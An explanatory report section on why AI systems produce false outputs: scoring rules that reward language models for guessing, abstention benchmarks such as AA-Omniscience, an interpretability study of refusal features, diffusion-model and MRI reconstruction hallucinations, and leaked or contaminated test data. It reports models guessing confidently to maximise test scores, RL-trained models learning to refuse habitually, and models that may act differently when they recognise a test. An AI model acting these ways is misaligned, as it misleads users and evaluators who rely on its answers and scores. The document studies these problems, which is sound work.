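Language models can also state falsehoods because they are a poor fit for a task, in which case more facts about the world would not help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the word contains only one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

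### Why guessing wins on most tests

The falsehoods survive later training partly because of how tests award points. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever p is above zero.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score of a guess is then

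p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only above a chosen level of confidence t, a tester can set k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is sure to get 60 questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on all 40, it can expect 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones.

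| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if the model guesses | Score if it declines the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | −28 | 60 |
| 9 | −220 | 60 |

An accuracy score puts the guesser eight points ahead, even though it produced 32 false answers and the cautious model produced none.

The SimpleQA figures given earlier show the same effect in real models. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. o4-mini ranks higher only if the penalty is below about 0.04 points per error. At a penalty of 1, even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored better by declining every question.

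Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential tests score uncertainty. Most came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers added SWE-bench, which sets programming tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Nine of the ten tests grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help solve the problem should get 3 or 4, so a partly false answer can still score higher than an honest refusal.

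Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. HELM contains hundreds of tests, including some in which "unknown" is the right answer. But developers advertise their models with results from the prominent tests, and adding a separate hallucination test does little to change the incentive to guess if the main scores still reward guesses. The first premise of the argument from test to use fails on tests that reward guesses, because a model can produce more confident false outputs without losing a point.

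### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from that incentive and how much from failing to recognise that it lacks the answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment.

Experiments with reinforcement learning, where the score directly shapes the model, provide better evidence for the incentive. When researchers in *KARL* (2026) rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose, but the models stopped declining to answer altogether and hallucinated often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

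Penalizing wrong answers can also make a model decline too often. *KARL* describes training with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Early in training, a model's several attempts at a hard question often included only wrong answers and refusals. Refusing earned the highest reward in the group, so training reinforced it, and the model began to decline habitually before it had learned to answer. Accuracy stopped improving and in some cases got worse.

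Human raters create a similar incentive without an answer key. Much of later training relies on people choosing between two replies. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer fluent, confident replies to hedged ones, and a model trained on those choices learns to sound sure.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question on existing tests. The added text would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above t, the penalty for a mistake, and the zero score for "I don't know". Some school exams have done this for years, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

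The test has to state its penalty for wrong answers because the right amount of caution depends on it. If the penalty were hidden, developers would argue about the correct value, and a model tuned for a lenient test would do badly on a strict one. Stating it means a single model could do best at every threshold by answering more questions when the penalty is low and fewer when it is high. Testers could check this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers across thresholds.

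In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), Moon tested whether models follow such a rule. The main experiment used 1,000 short factual questions and four small open models, each saved at three stages of later training. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions averaged between −0.23 and −1.08 points per question, worse than the zero they would have scored by declining every question.

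On half of the questions, Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At the 75% threshold, this raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one point. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. The models declined more often because they were given the option to abstain, and the size of the penalty had almost no effect.

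A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To rule this out, Moon supplied the estimate. Each model saw one of its own answers with a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 80%", and had to give the answer or abstain. A model that follows the rule gives this answer at a threshold of 50% and withholds it at 90%. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so the models largely ignored the threshold even when they were given the probability.

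These were small models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger ones adjust more to the threshold. According to Moon, four leading models in a later case study by Kalai and colleagues declined more questions as the threshold rose, though all of them still scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%. Stating the penalty therefore makes a test fairer, but developers would also have to train models to use it.

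Software can also apply the threshold outside the model. It can ask the model in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct, recalibrate the resulting probability and show the answer only if the probability is high enough. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers shown. But when Moon calibrated this method on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than the simple line offering "I abstain".

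### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Finished chatbots decline some questions, so something inside them must separate the questions they answer from those they refuse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, looked for this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. Their study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, breaks the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and traces how these features strengthen or weaken one another.

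Researchers found that one language model declined to answer by default. A user's question activated a group of "can't answer" features, but if it mentioned a familiar name, "known entity" features suppressed them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "basketball" because his name activated the "known entity" features. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it answered that it did not know. The researchers then artificially activated the "known entity" features during the question about Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess.

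The same thing can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. A model can recognise a name without having the fact in question, so obscure questions about well-known people and organisations are especially risky. West Ham United and Maccabi Tel Aviv are both familiar names, but nobody has shown that this mechanism produced the match in the police report. The evidence comes from a few prompts to one model, and Anthropic's method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

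*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested the default refusal more broadly by asking 57 language models how much they knew about each of 200 made-up microbe names. The prompt explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species, but 33.6% of the replies indicated some level of knowledge. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so an explicit option to decline is enough for some models but not others.

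OpenAI ran a similar test with pictures when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, so the only honest reply was that there was no chart to read. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. CharXiv normally includes the images, so it does not test how a model responds when one is missing.

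### The most accurate model and the most cautious one

Some newer tests do count declined answers. The company Artificial Analysis introduced one in 2025, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. It asks short, difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models can't search the web, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than getting an answer wrong. Another language model sorts the replies into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a declined. The test has three measures:

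- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. The net score applies a penalty of 1 for each false answer, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores zero.

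That would have been a good result in November 2025, when only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores have since risen sharply. The table uses results from the original version of the test, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
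|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 gave about the same number of wrong answers, for different reasons. Haiku got few questions right but often declined to answer, while Fable 5 had far fewer gaps in its knowledge but usually guessed when it lacked an answer. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but also guessed more often, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that these two effects cancelled out in the net score.

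The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives its size as 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It did not get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was about 12/21, or 57%. Rounding in the published scores could put the rate anywhere between 51% and 63%, so the model gave a false answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

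Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Carbon therefore gave false answers to at most about 4% of all the questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share or less. But three settings of Fable 5.2 took the top places for net score, so Carbon's net score was no higher than 64. Together, these figures mean that Carbon answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. According to OpenAI, size need not matter here because a model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with a little has to work out whether it knows enough.

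Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning that it gives false answers to 4% of the other questions, or 1.6% of the total. If each correct answer earns one point and each false answer loses one, this model scores 58 per 100 questions and Fable 5.2 scores 67. If each false answer loses three points, the first model scores 55 and Fable 5.2 scores 43.

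The hallucination rate can mislead when users read it alone. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one that it now declines, and nothing else changed. It would give the same number of false answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Users who want to know how often they will see a false answer need the share of all questions that the model gets wrong. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, which is more than most leaderboards give to declining.

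### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Some researchers hold that no amount of training can remove hallucinations. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a technique from the theory of computation.

1. List all the possible language models of some kind as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and list all possible questions as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
2. Define a world in which the right answer to question sₙ differs from the outputs of all the first n models on the list.
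3. The model h₅ is then wrong on s₅, s₆ and every later question. The same holds for any other model from its own place on the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it defines hallucination as any output that differs from the right answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever an answer exists. The proof also constructs the "right answers" to defeat the models, so the theorem does not show how often a model will fail on questions people ask.

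Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample to the broader claim is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Their bound implies that such a program must be badly calibrated as a model of language, with a large δ, but a finished product doesn't have to imitate its training text.

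People who disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable define the word differently. It is inevitable if declining to answer counts as hallucination, but a system can avoid it if only false statements count. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* says that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, but this does not follow for a system that can decline to answer.

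The counterexample also has a weakness, because people don't generally want a chatbot that answers only from a fixed list. A general assistant has to determine whether its answer to each new question is good enough to give, which is the Is-It-Valid task again, and it will sometimes be wrong. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. An assistant can make fewer false statements by declining more often, but to eliminate them it would have to decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

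### What declining costs the user

A model can decline to answer more often without losing many correct answers. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. Few users would refuse that trade, although these are different models, so caution may not explain all of the difference.

Abstaining can also lose many correct answers. The small models in Moon's experiment got between 35% and 61% of the questions right when required to answer every one. When given the line offering "I abstain", they answered only 9% on average. So on roughly a quarter or more of all the questions, they gave no answer even though they would probably have been right. Someone using such a model would soon switch to another, perhaps one that guesses.

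The penalty formula also gives users a rule for when a model should answer. If a false answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). In a pub quiz, k might be close to zero, so the model should guess. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the question, the product and the person asking.

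Instead of declining to answer, a model can often give a less precise answer, such as "sometime in autumn" rather than an invented date, leave out a detail it can't support, or ask what the user meant. Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for these replies or for declining. How useful it is to decline depends on what the user can do next. A police officer told that the assistant could find no earlier match in the UK could have checked the club's fixture list. A user with no other source loses more when the model declines, but is also less able to notice when it is wrong.

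## Why generated and reconstructed images show things that are not there

Unlike a chatbot, which can decline to answer, an image network has to give every pixel a value, even where it has no information. Whether an invented detail is an error depends on the task. When someone asks for a picture of a hand, the network makes one up, so there is no real hand to compare it with. A blurred photograph or the data from a fast MRI scan records a real scene or patient, so any detail the network invents when reconstructing the image is a factual error. The sharpened frame of the Minneapolis shooting was an attempt to recover a real scene, so the agent's missing head was a false output.

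### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Diffusion models are the noise-removing image generators described earlier. In training, the network sees a mixture of a picture x₀ and random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t rises, so late steps are nearly pure noise. Subtracting the network's estimate of the noise, ε̂, gives a guess at the clean picture:

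x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

Generation runs the steps in reverse. The noise estimate also gives the score, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture would raise its probability fastest.

### Mode interpolation

Training pictures form clusters, or modes, with gaps between them. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that diffusion models can produce samples in these gaps. Their simplest experiment used single numbers instead of pictures. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, where each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster, so the training data contained nothing like it. When they generated 100 million numbers with the model, some fell between the clusters.

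A simplified version shows why. Suppose every training number is exactly 1 or 2, and the noise has standard deviation s. The best estimate of the clean number, given a noisy number x, is

1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 1.5)/s²))

With s = 0.1, the estimate rises from 1.007 at x = 1.45 to 1.993 at x = 1.55, almost the whole way from one cluster to the other. Neural networks have trouble learning such sudden jumps, and the trained model followed a gentler slope. It therefore gave estimates between the clusters when x was near the middle, and the remaining steps didn't always move the number into one cluster or the other. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score with the exact one, no numbers landed in the gaps, which is good evidence that the gentler slope caused the numbers that had landed there.

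The model produced fewer samples in the gaps between clusters when it had more training data, when it used more steps and when the clusters were further apart. In a grid of 25 clusters, it interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

The researchers then trained a network on small black-and-white pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared half the time and never more than once per picture. About 5% of the generated pictures contained two of the same shape. The network had mixed training pictures in its internal representation rather than pixel by pixel. In that representation, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom.

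Finally, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and it produced hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The training photographs showed the hands clearly, so these errors can't be due only to held objects hiding people's fingers, a common explanation for models trained on web photographs. The evidence for interpolation is weaker here than for the numbers, because nobody knows the exact score for photographs of hands and the researchers couldn't repeat their decisive test. They call interpolation a potential explanation.

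### Detecting the fault during generation

The steps that produce a picture of a six-fingered hand often show uncertainty that the finished picture does not. At every step, the model makes a new estimate of the clean picture. For normal samples the estimate settles, while for interpolated ones it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of these estimates over a range of steps and rejected samples with high variance. With the shapes, this removed 95% of the faulty pictures and kept 95% of the others.

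For hands, the filter removed 80% of the faulty pictures and kept 81% of the normal ones. The researchers had labelled 88 normal hands and 40 faulty ones, so the filter would leave about 71 normal and 8 faulty. This would reduce the faulty share from 31% to 10%, but would also discard about 17 normal pictures.

Later studies support parts of this account and complicate others. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows mathematically that an overly smooth score leaks probability into the gaps, at an exponential rate that depends on how steeply the score can change. That paper and *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) both make the score steeper, which reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. *RODS* (2025) found that faulty samples often go wrong in the middle of the generation process, so a few steps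 may determine whether a sample is faulty.

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025), raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 worked on simpler synthetic pictures but often failed to correct the number of fingers on hands. Interpolation is not always a fault, however. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that users sometimes want combinations of attributes that never occur together in the training data. A generator confined to the clusters in its training data could not produce them.

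### Many images fit the same measurements

A perfect score function would not solve the problem of recovering a real image, because the measurements themselves leave part of the image open. Suppose a scanner examines a patch of four pixels but records only the sum of each row and each column. Here are two patches it might be looking at:

| | Even patch | Patch with two bright spots |
|---|---|---|
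| Top row | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| Bottom row | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Row sums | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Column sums | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

Any three of the four sums determine the fourth, so the sums don't contain enough information to recover four pixels. If x is the list of pixels and A is the matrix that adds them up, the measurements are y = Ax. The two patches differ by z = (3, −3, −3, 3), and Az = 0, so adding any multiple of z to a patch leaves the measurements unchanged. The null space of A is the set of all such undetectable differences.

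A network has to choose among these patches using what it learned in training. If most of its training images were even, it will tend to erase real spots. If many had spots, it may add them to a patient who has none. Checking the result against the measurements can't reveal either mistake, since both patches fit them perfectly.

It could also return the average of the two patches, 6.5 and 3.5, which is wrong by 1.5 at every pixel whichever patch is real. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to show that any reconstruction method has a worst-case error of at least half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the same data. Training for a low average error favours the in-between answer, which looks blurred, while training for realism favours a crisp answer that may be wrong.

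This problem is larger for sharpening software. To enlarge a photograph fourfold in each direction, the software has to fill in 16 pixels for every one it receives.

Noise adds to the ambiguity because images then need to match the measurements only approximately. Iagaru and colleagues trained one network design to enlarge shrunken pictures of handwritten digits at three noise levels. They inspected the first 100 test pictures by eye and found no hallucinations with zero noise, some at the middle level and more at the highest.

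### Small changes in the data

Ambiguity can also make a network unstable. Suppose the sums for the two patches differed by 0.01 instead of being equal. A network that reconstructs both patches correctly has to change each pixel by 3 in response to a difference of 0.01, so a little noise could add or remove the spots. This is the core argument of *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020), and it means a network can become less stable by becoming more accurate on its test images.

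Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and CT. For several of the networks, they used a program to search for the small change to the image or its measurements that would alter the reconstruction most. With one network, Deep MRI, invisible changes produced false features that a doctor could not easily dismiss.

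The researchers also added playing-card symbols and lettering to images to see whether small details survived. Deep MRI preserved them, although its training images had contained nothing similar, while a CT network trained only on ellipses lost them all. Three of the networks even produced worse images when given more measurements than they were trained with.

Older methods, which use fixed mathematical rules instead of training, withstood the same changes. But the comparison was uneven, because the program had computed those changes to fool the networks. According to *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, Darestani and colleagues found that traditional methods are sensitive too, and that networks are more robust.

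Gottschling and colleagues prove that purely random noise can trigger instability with a probability above zero, but that probability could be very small, so the proof does not show how often instability matters in practice. Their demonstration used the most damaging of 100 random noise patterns.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

Radiologists have also found false details without anyone searching for a worst case. An MRI scanner records an image as a set of spatial frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones, one line at a time. Skipping lines shortens the scan, and a network can fill in the missing data. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes a competition to do this for brain scans. The organisers deleted three-quarters or seven-eighths of the lines from complete scans and gave entrants the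 rest. They withheld the complete versions of 894 scans to check the entrants' reconstructions against.

Eight groups sent in 19 entries. The organisers ranked them by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. A perfect match scores 1. Six radiologists then compared the top three entries in each track with the complete scans, without knowing which team had made which image.

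In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the finalist with the highest SSIM. But they noticed hallucinations in some of the leading entries. One network had added a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another had added a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft, and a third had added a false groove or vessel. In some images, a network had made an abnormality look like normal anatomy, which could lead a doctor to miss a disease.

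All these images had high SSIM scores. The organisers knew of no automated way to check for hallucinations, so the radiologists had to find them by comparing the images with the complete scans. Several radiologists also said that none of the images made from one-eighth of the data would be acceptable for clinical use.

### Results from current scanners

Hospitals now use commercial versions of this technology, and the results are often good. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists compared 113 pairs of images from 26 patients without knowing which came from Deep Resolve, a Siemens product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Deep Resolve halved scan times and preserved image quality. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025)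 studied 47 patients and found that a network that also sharpens the image helped readers detect tumours. The study compared it with another network, so it doesn't show how either compares with a conventional scan.

An image can be of good quality and still contain new faults. Iagaru and colleagues quote an evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost in which 94.5% of the accelerated image sets had good or fair quality, but 84.8% contained new artifacts. They cite this as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. The danger is probably smaller than the 84.8% figure suggests, because "artifact" also covers flaws that a radiologist would recognise as such.

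*Deep learning reconstruction improves detection of focal liver lesions in hepatobiliary phase* reports that readers found more lesions with a network's thinner image slices. The researchers had not established how many of the additional lesions were real, so the higher count may not be an improvement. False details also become more likely as scans get faster, according to *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, because fewer measurements constrain the image.

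### How averages hide a false detail

Developers often judge a reconstruction by its root-mean-square error (RMSE). For N pixels with true values x_i and reconstructed values x̂_i:

RMSE = √( Σ (x̂_i − x_i)² / N )

Imagine that two networks reconstruct the same scan, which has 320 × 320 = 102,400 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Network A is off by 0.02 at every pixel, a faint grain. Network B is off by only 0.015, except in a square of 8 × 8 pixels, where it has drawn a lesion that is 0.3 too bright. Its mean squared error is

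(102,336 × 0.015² + 64 × 0.3²) / 102,400 = 0.000281

and the square root of that is 0.0168.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| False lesion | No | Yes |
| RMSE, whole image | 0.0200 | 0.0168 |
| RMSE, 8 × 8 square | 0.020 | 0.300 |

Network B scores better, even though it has added a lesion that is not there. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, another common measure, would give the same ranking because it depends on the same error.

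SSIM compares images in small windows, but averaging the window scores has a similar effect. With windows seven pixels wide, only 196 of the 98,596 windows in this image touch the false lesion. Even if their scores all fell from 1 to 0, the average would drop by 0.002, about half the winner's 0.004 lead over the runner-up in the fastMRI track with a quarter of the data.

Image generators need a different kind of test, because a newly made picture has no true version to compare it with. Developers usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. A classifier called Inception converts each picture into a list of numerical features. If μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary together, then

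FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real pictures, and an extra finger raises it by 1. If one generated picture in 100 has an extra finger and the rest are perfect, the FID is about 0.00012. A faint tint that raises the feature by 0.1 in every picture gives an FID of 0.01, about 80 times as high. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* found only a weak correlation between how often a model got counts wrong and its scores on perceptual measures.

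These scores reveal blur, noise and poor variety, and in the fastMRI challenge SSIM mostly matched the radiologists' judgments of which finalist was best. But a false lesion barely changes the scores, so for this kind of failure a good score is little evidence that the test measures what matters in use.

### Measures that look for local errors

One correction is to measure error over smaller areas. In the example, the RMSE of the 8 × 8 square is 15 times higher for Network B than for Network A. Iagaru and colleagues use similar regional measures, but someone has to choose the region, and a hallucination can appear anywhere.

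*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method FDA researchers developed to search for hallucinations. The software moves a small window across the reconstruction and a reference scan together, and at each position it calculates how well the two patches agree at every level of detail. Coarse patterns nearly always agree and the finest are mostly noise, so the levels in between provide the useful evidence. If the patches stop agreeing at too coarse a level, the software flags the patch for an expert to examine.

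The developers have to set the cut-off, for instance by using hallucinations that experts have already marked. A stricter cut-off catches more false details but also flags more faithful patches. The method also needs a complete reference scan, so it can be used only in testing before release. Routine use provides no such scan, because fast scans are meant to replace complete ones.

Some methods work without a reference. One approach generates several reconstructions from the same data and treats the areas where they differ as doubtful. But reconstructions that rely on the same mistaken training can all show the same detail that isn't there. Iagaru and colleagues instead search a collection of stored images for two that fit the new measurements but differ from each other. Such a pair proves that the measurements don't determine a single image. With the fastMRI data, the search rarely found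 even one stored image that fitted.

Their other method tests one suspicious detail at a time. To check a possible cyst, a user replaces it with healthy tissue from another image, and software removes every part of the change that the scanner would have detected. If the result still looks realistic, the measurements can't show whether the cyst exists. The method only tests details that the user thinks to check, and it needs an exact linear model of the scanner.

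*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) concluded that having radiologists examine the images was the best available safeguard. Radiologists can recognise a streak or a band as a fault, but a realistic false vessel looks like a real one. Kc and colleagues describe a CT scan in which a network turned one loop of bowel into two, an error that became clear only when the image was compared with the reference. In the evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, two patients' scans showed new marks in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, showed no lesions there.

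## Faults in the test itself: leaked answers, wrong labels and recognised tests

The organisers of the fastMRI challenge withheld the complete scans, so no entrant could train on them. The scans also recorded real patients, which gave the radiologists a trustworthy answer key. Many tests lack one or both safeguards, so answers can leak into training or the answer key can be wrong. Some language models can also distinguish a test from real use, and if they then answer differently, the test results may not reflect how they behave in use.

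### Scans of the same patient in training and test

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches training. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes it as a spurious link between inputs and answers that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. A network that relies on this link scores well on the test, but the link is missing from new data.

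Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, five from each of 2,000 patients, and a developer picks 2,000 scans at random for the test set. For any scan in the test set, the chance that the same patient's other four scans are all there too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The network has therefore trained on another scan of the same patient for 99.8% of the test scans. It can do well by recognising a patient's anatomy and repeating that patient's diagnosis. If it is right on 98% of scans from patients it has seen and 70% of scans from new patients, its test accuracy is

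0.998 × 98% + 0.002 × 70% = 97.9%

The measured error rate is about 2%, but the rate among the hospital's next patients will be 30%. The 3-point margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 2,000 cases doesn't apply here, because the test scans are not independent draws from those new patients.

The developer can prevent this by splitting the data by patient, so that all five of a patient's scans go to the same side of the split. The test set then contains 400 patients. Scans of one person are not independent, so a safe margin counts each patient as one case and comes to 6.8 points.

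Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but used images of the same patients for training and testing. Leakage can also occur when researchers prepare the data before splitting it. For example, if they copy rare cases to balance the dataset, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. Another study predicted high blood pressure using inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

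The survey found 17 scientific fields in which reviewers had reported leakage, affecting 329 papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counts 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are minimum counts of known cases, so they don't show what share of all research has the problem. They also include some faults that this report treats as distribution shift, such as testing on an unrepresentative group of patients.

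Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published work on predicting civil wars. In every paper they reviewed that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method, the claim failed because of leakage. When they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. Reading the papers alone would not have revealed these errors, so a developer who relies on a published accuracy figure may need the data and code to check it.

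### Test answers in a language model's training text

Splitting by patient has no easy equivalent for a language model trained on much of the public web. People post test questions and answers online, and web crawlers collect them for training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Training on this text makes the model more likely to reproduce the answers. If a model would get 60% of the questions right unaided but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Its measured error rate falls from 40% to 32%, although it is no better at new questions.

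The most prominent recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a public software project. The model reads a report of a fault or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. Developers came to quote SWE-bench Verified scores whenever they released a leading model, but OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

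To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 rounds, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the fix and the description when given only a problem's identification code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.

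OpenAI also had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole test). Some of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions for not using a particular function name that was missing from the problem description. Others checked for features that were not in the description.

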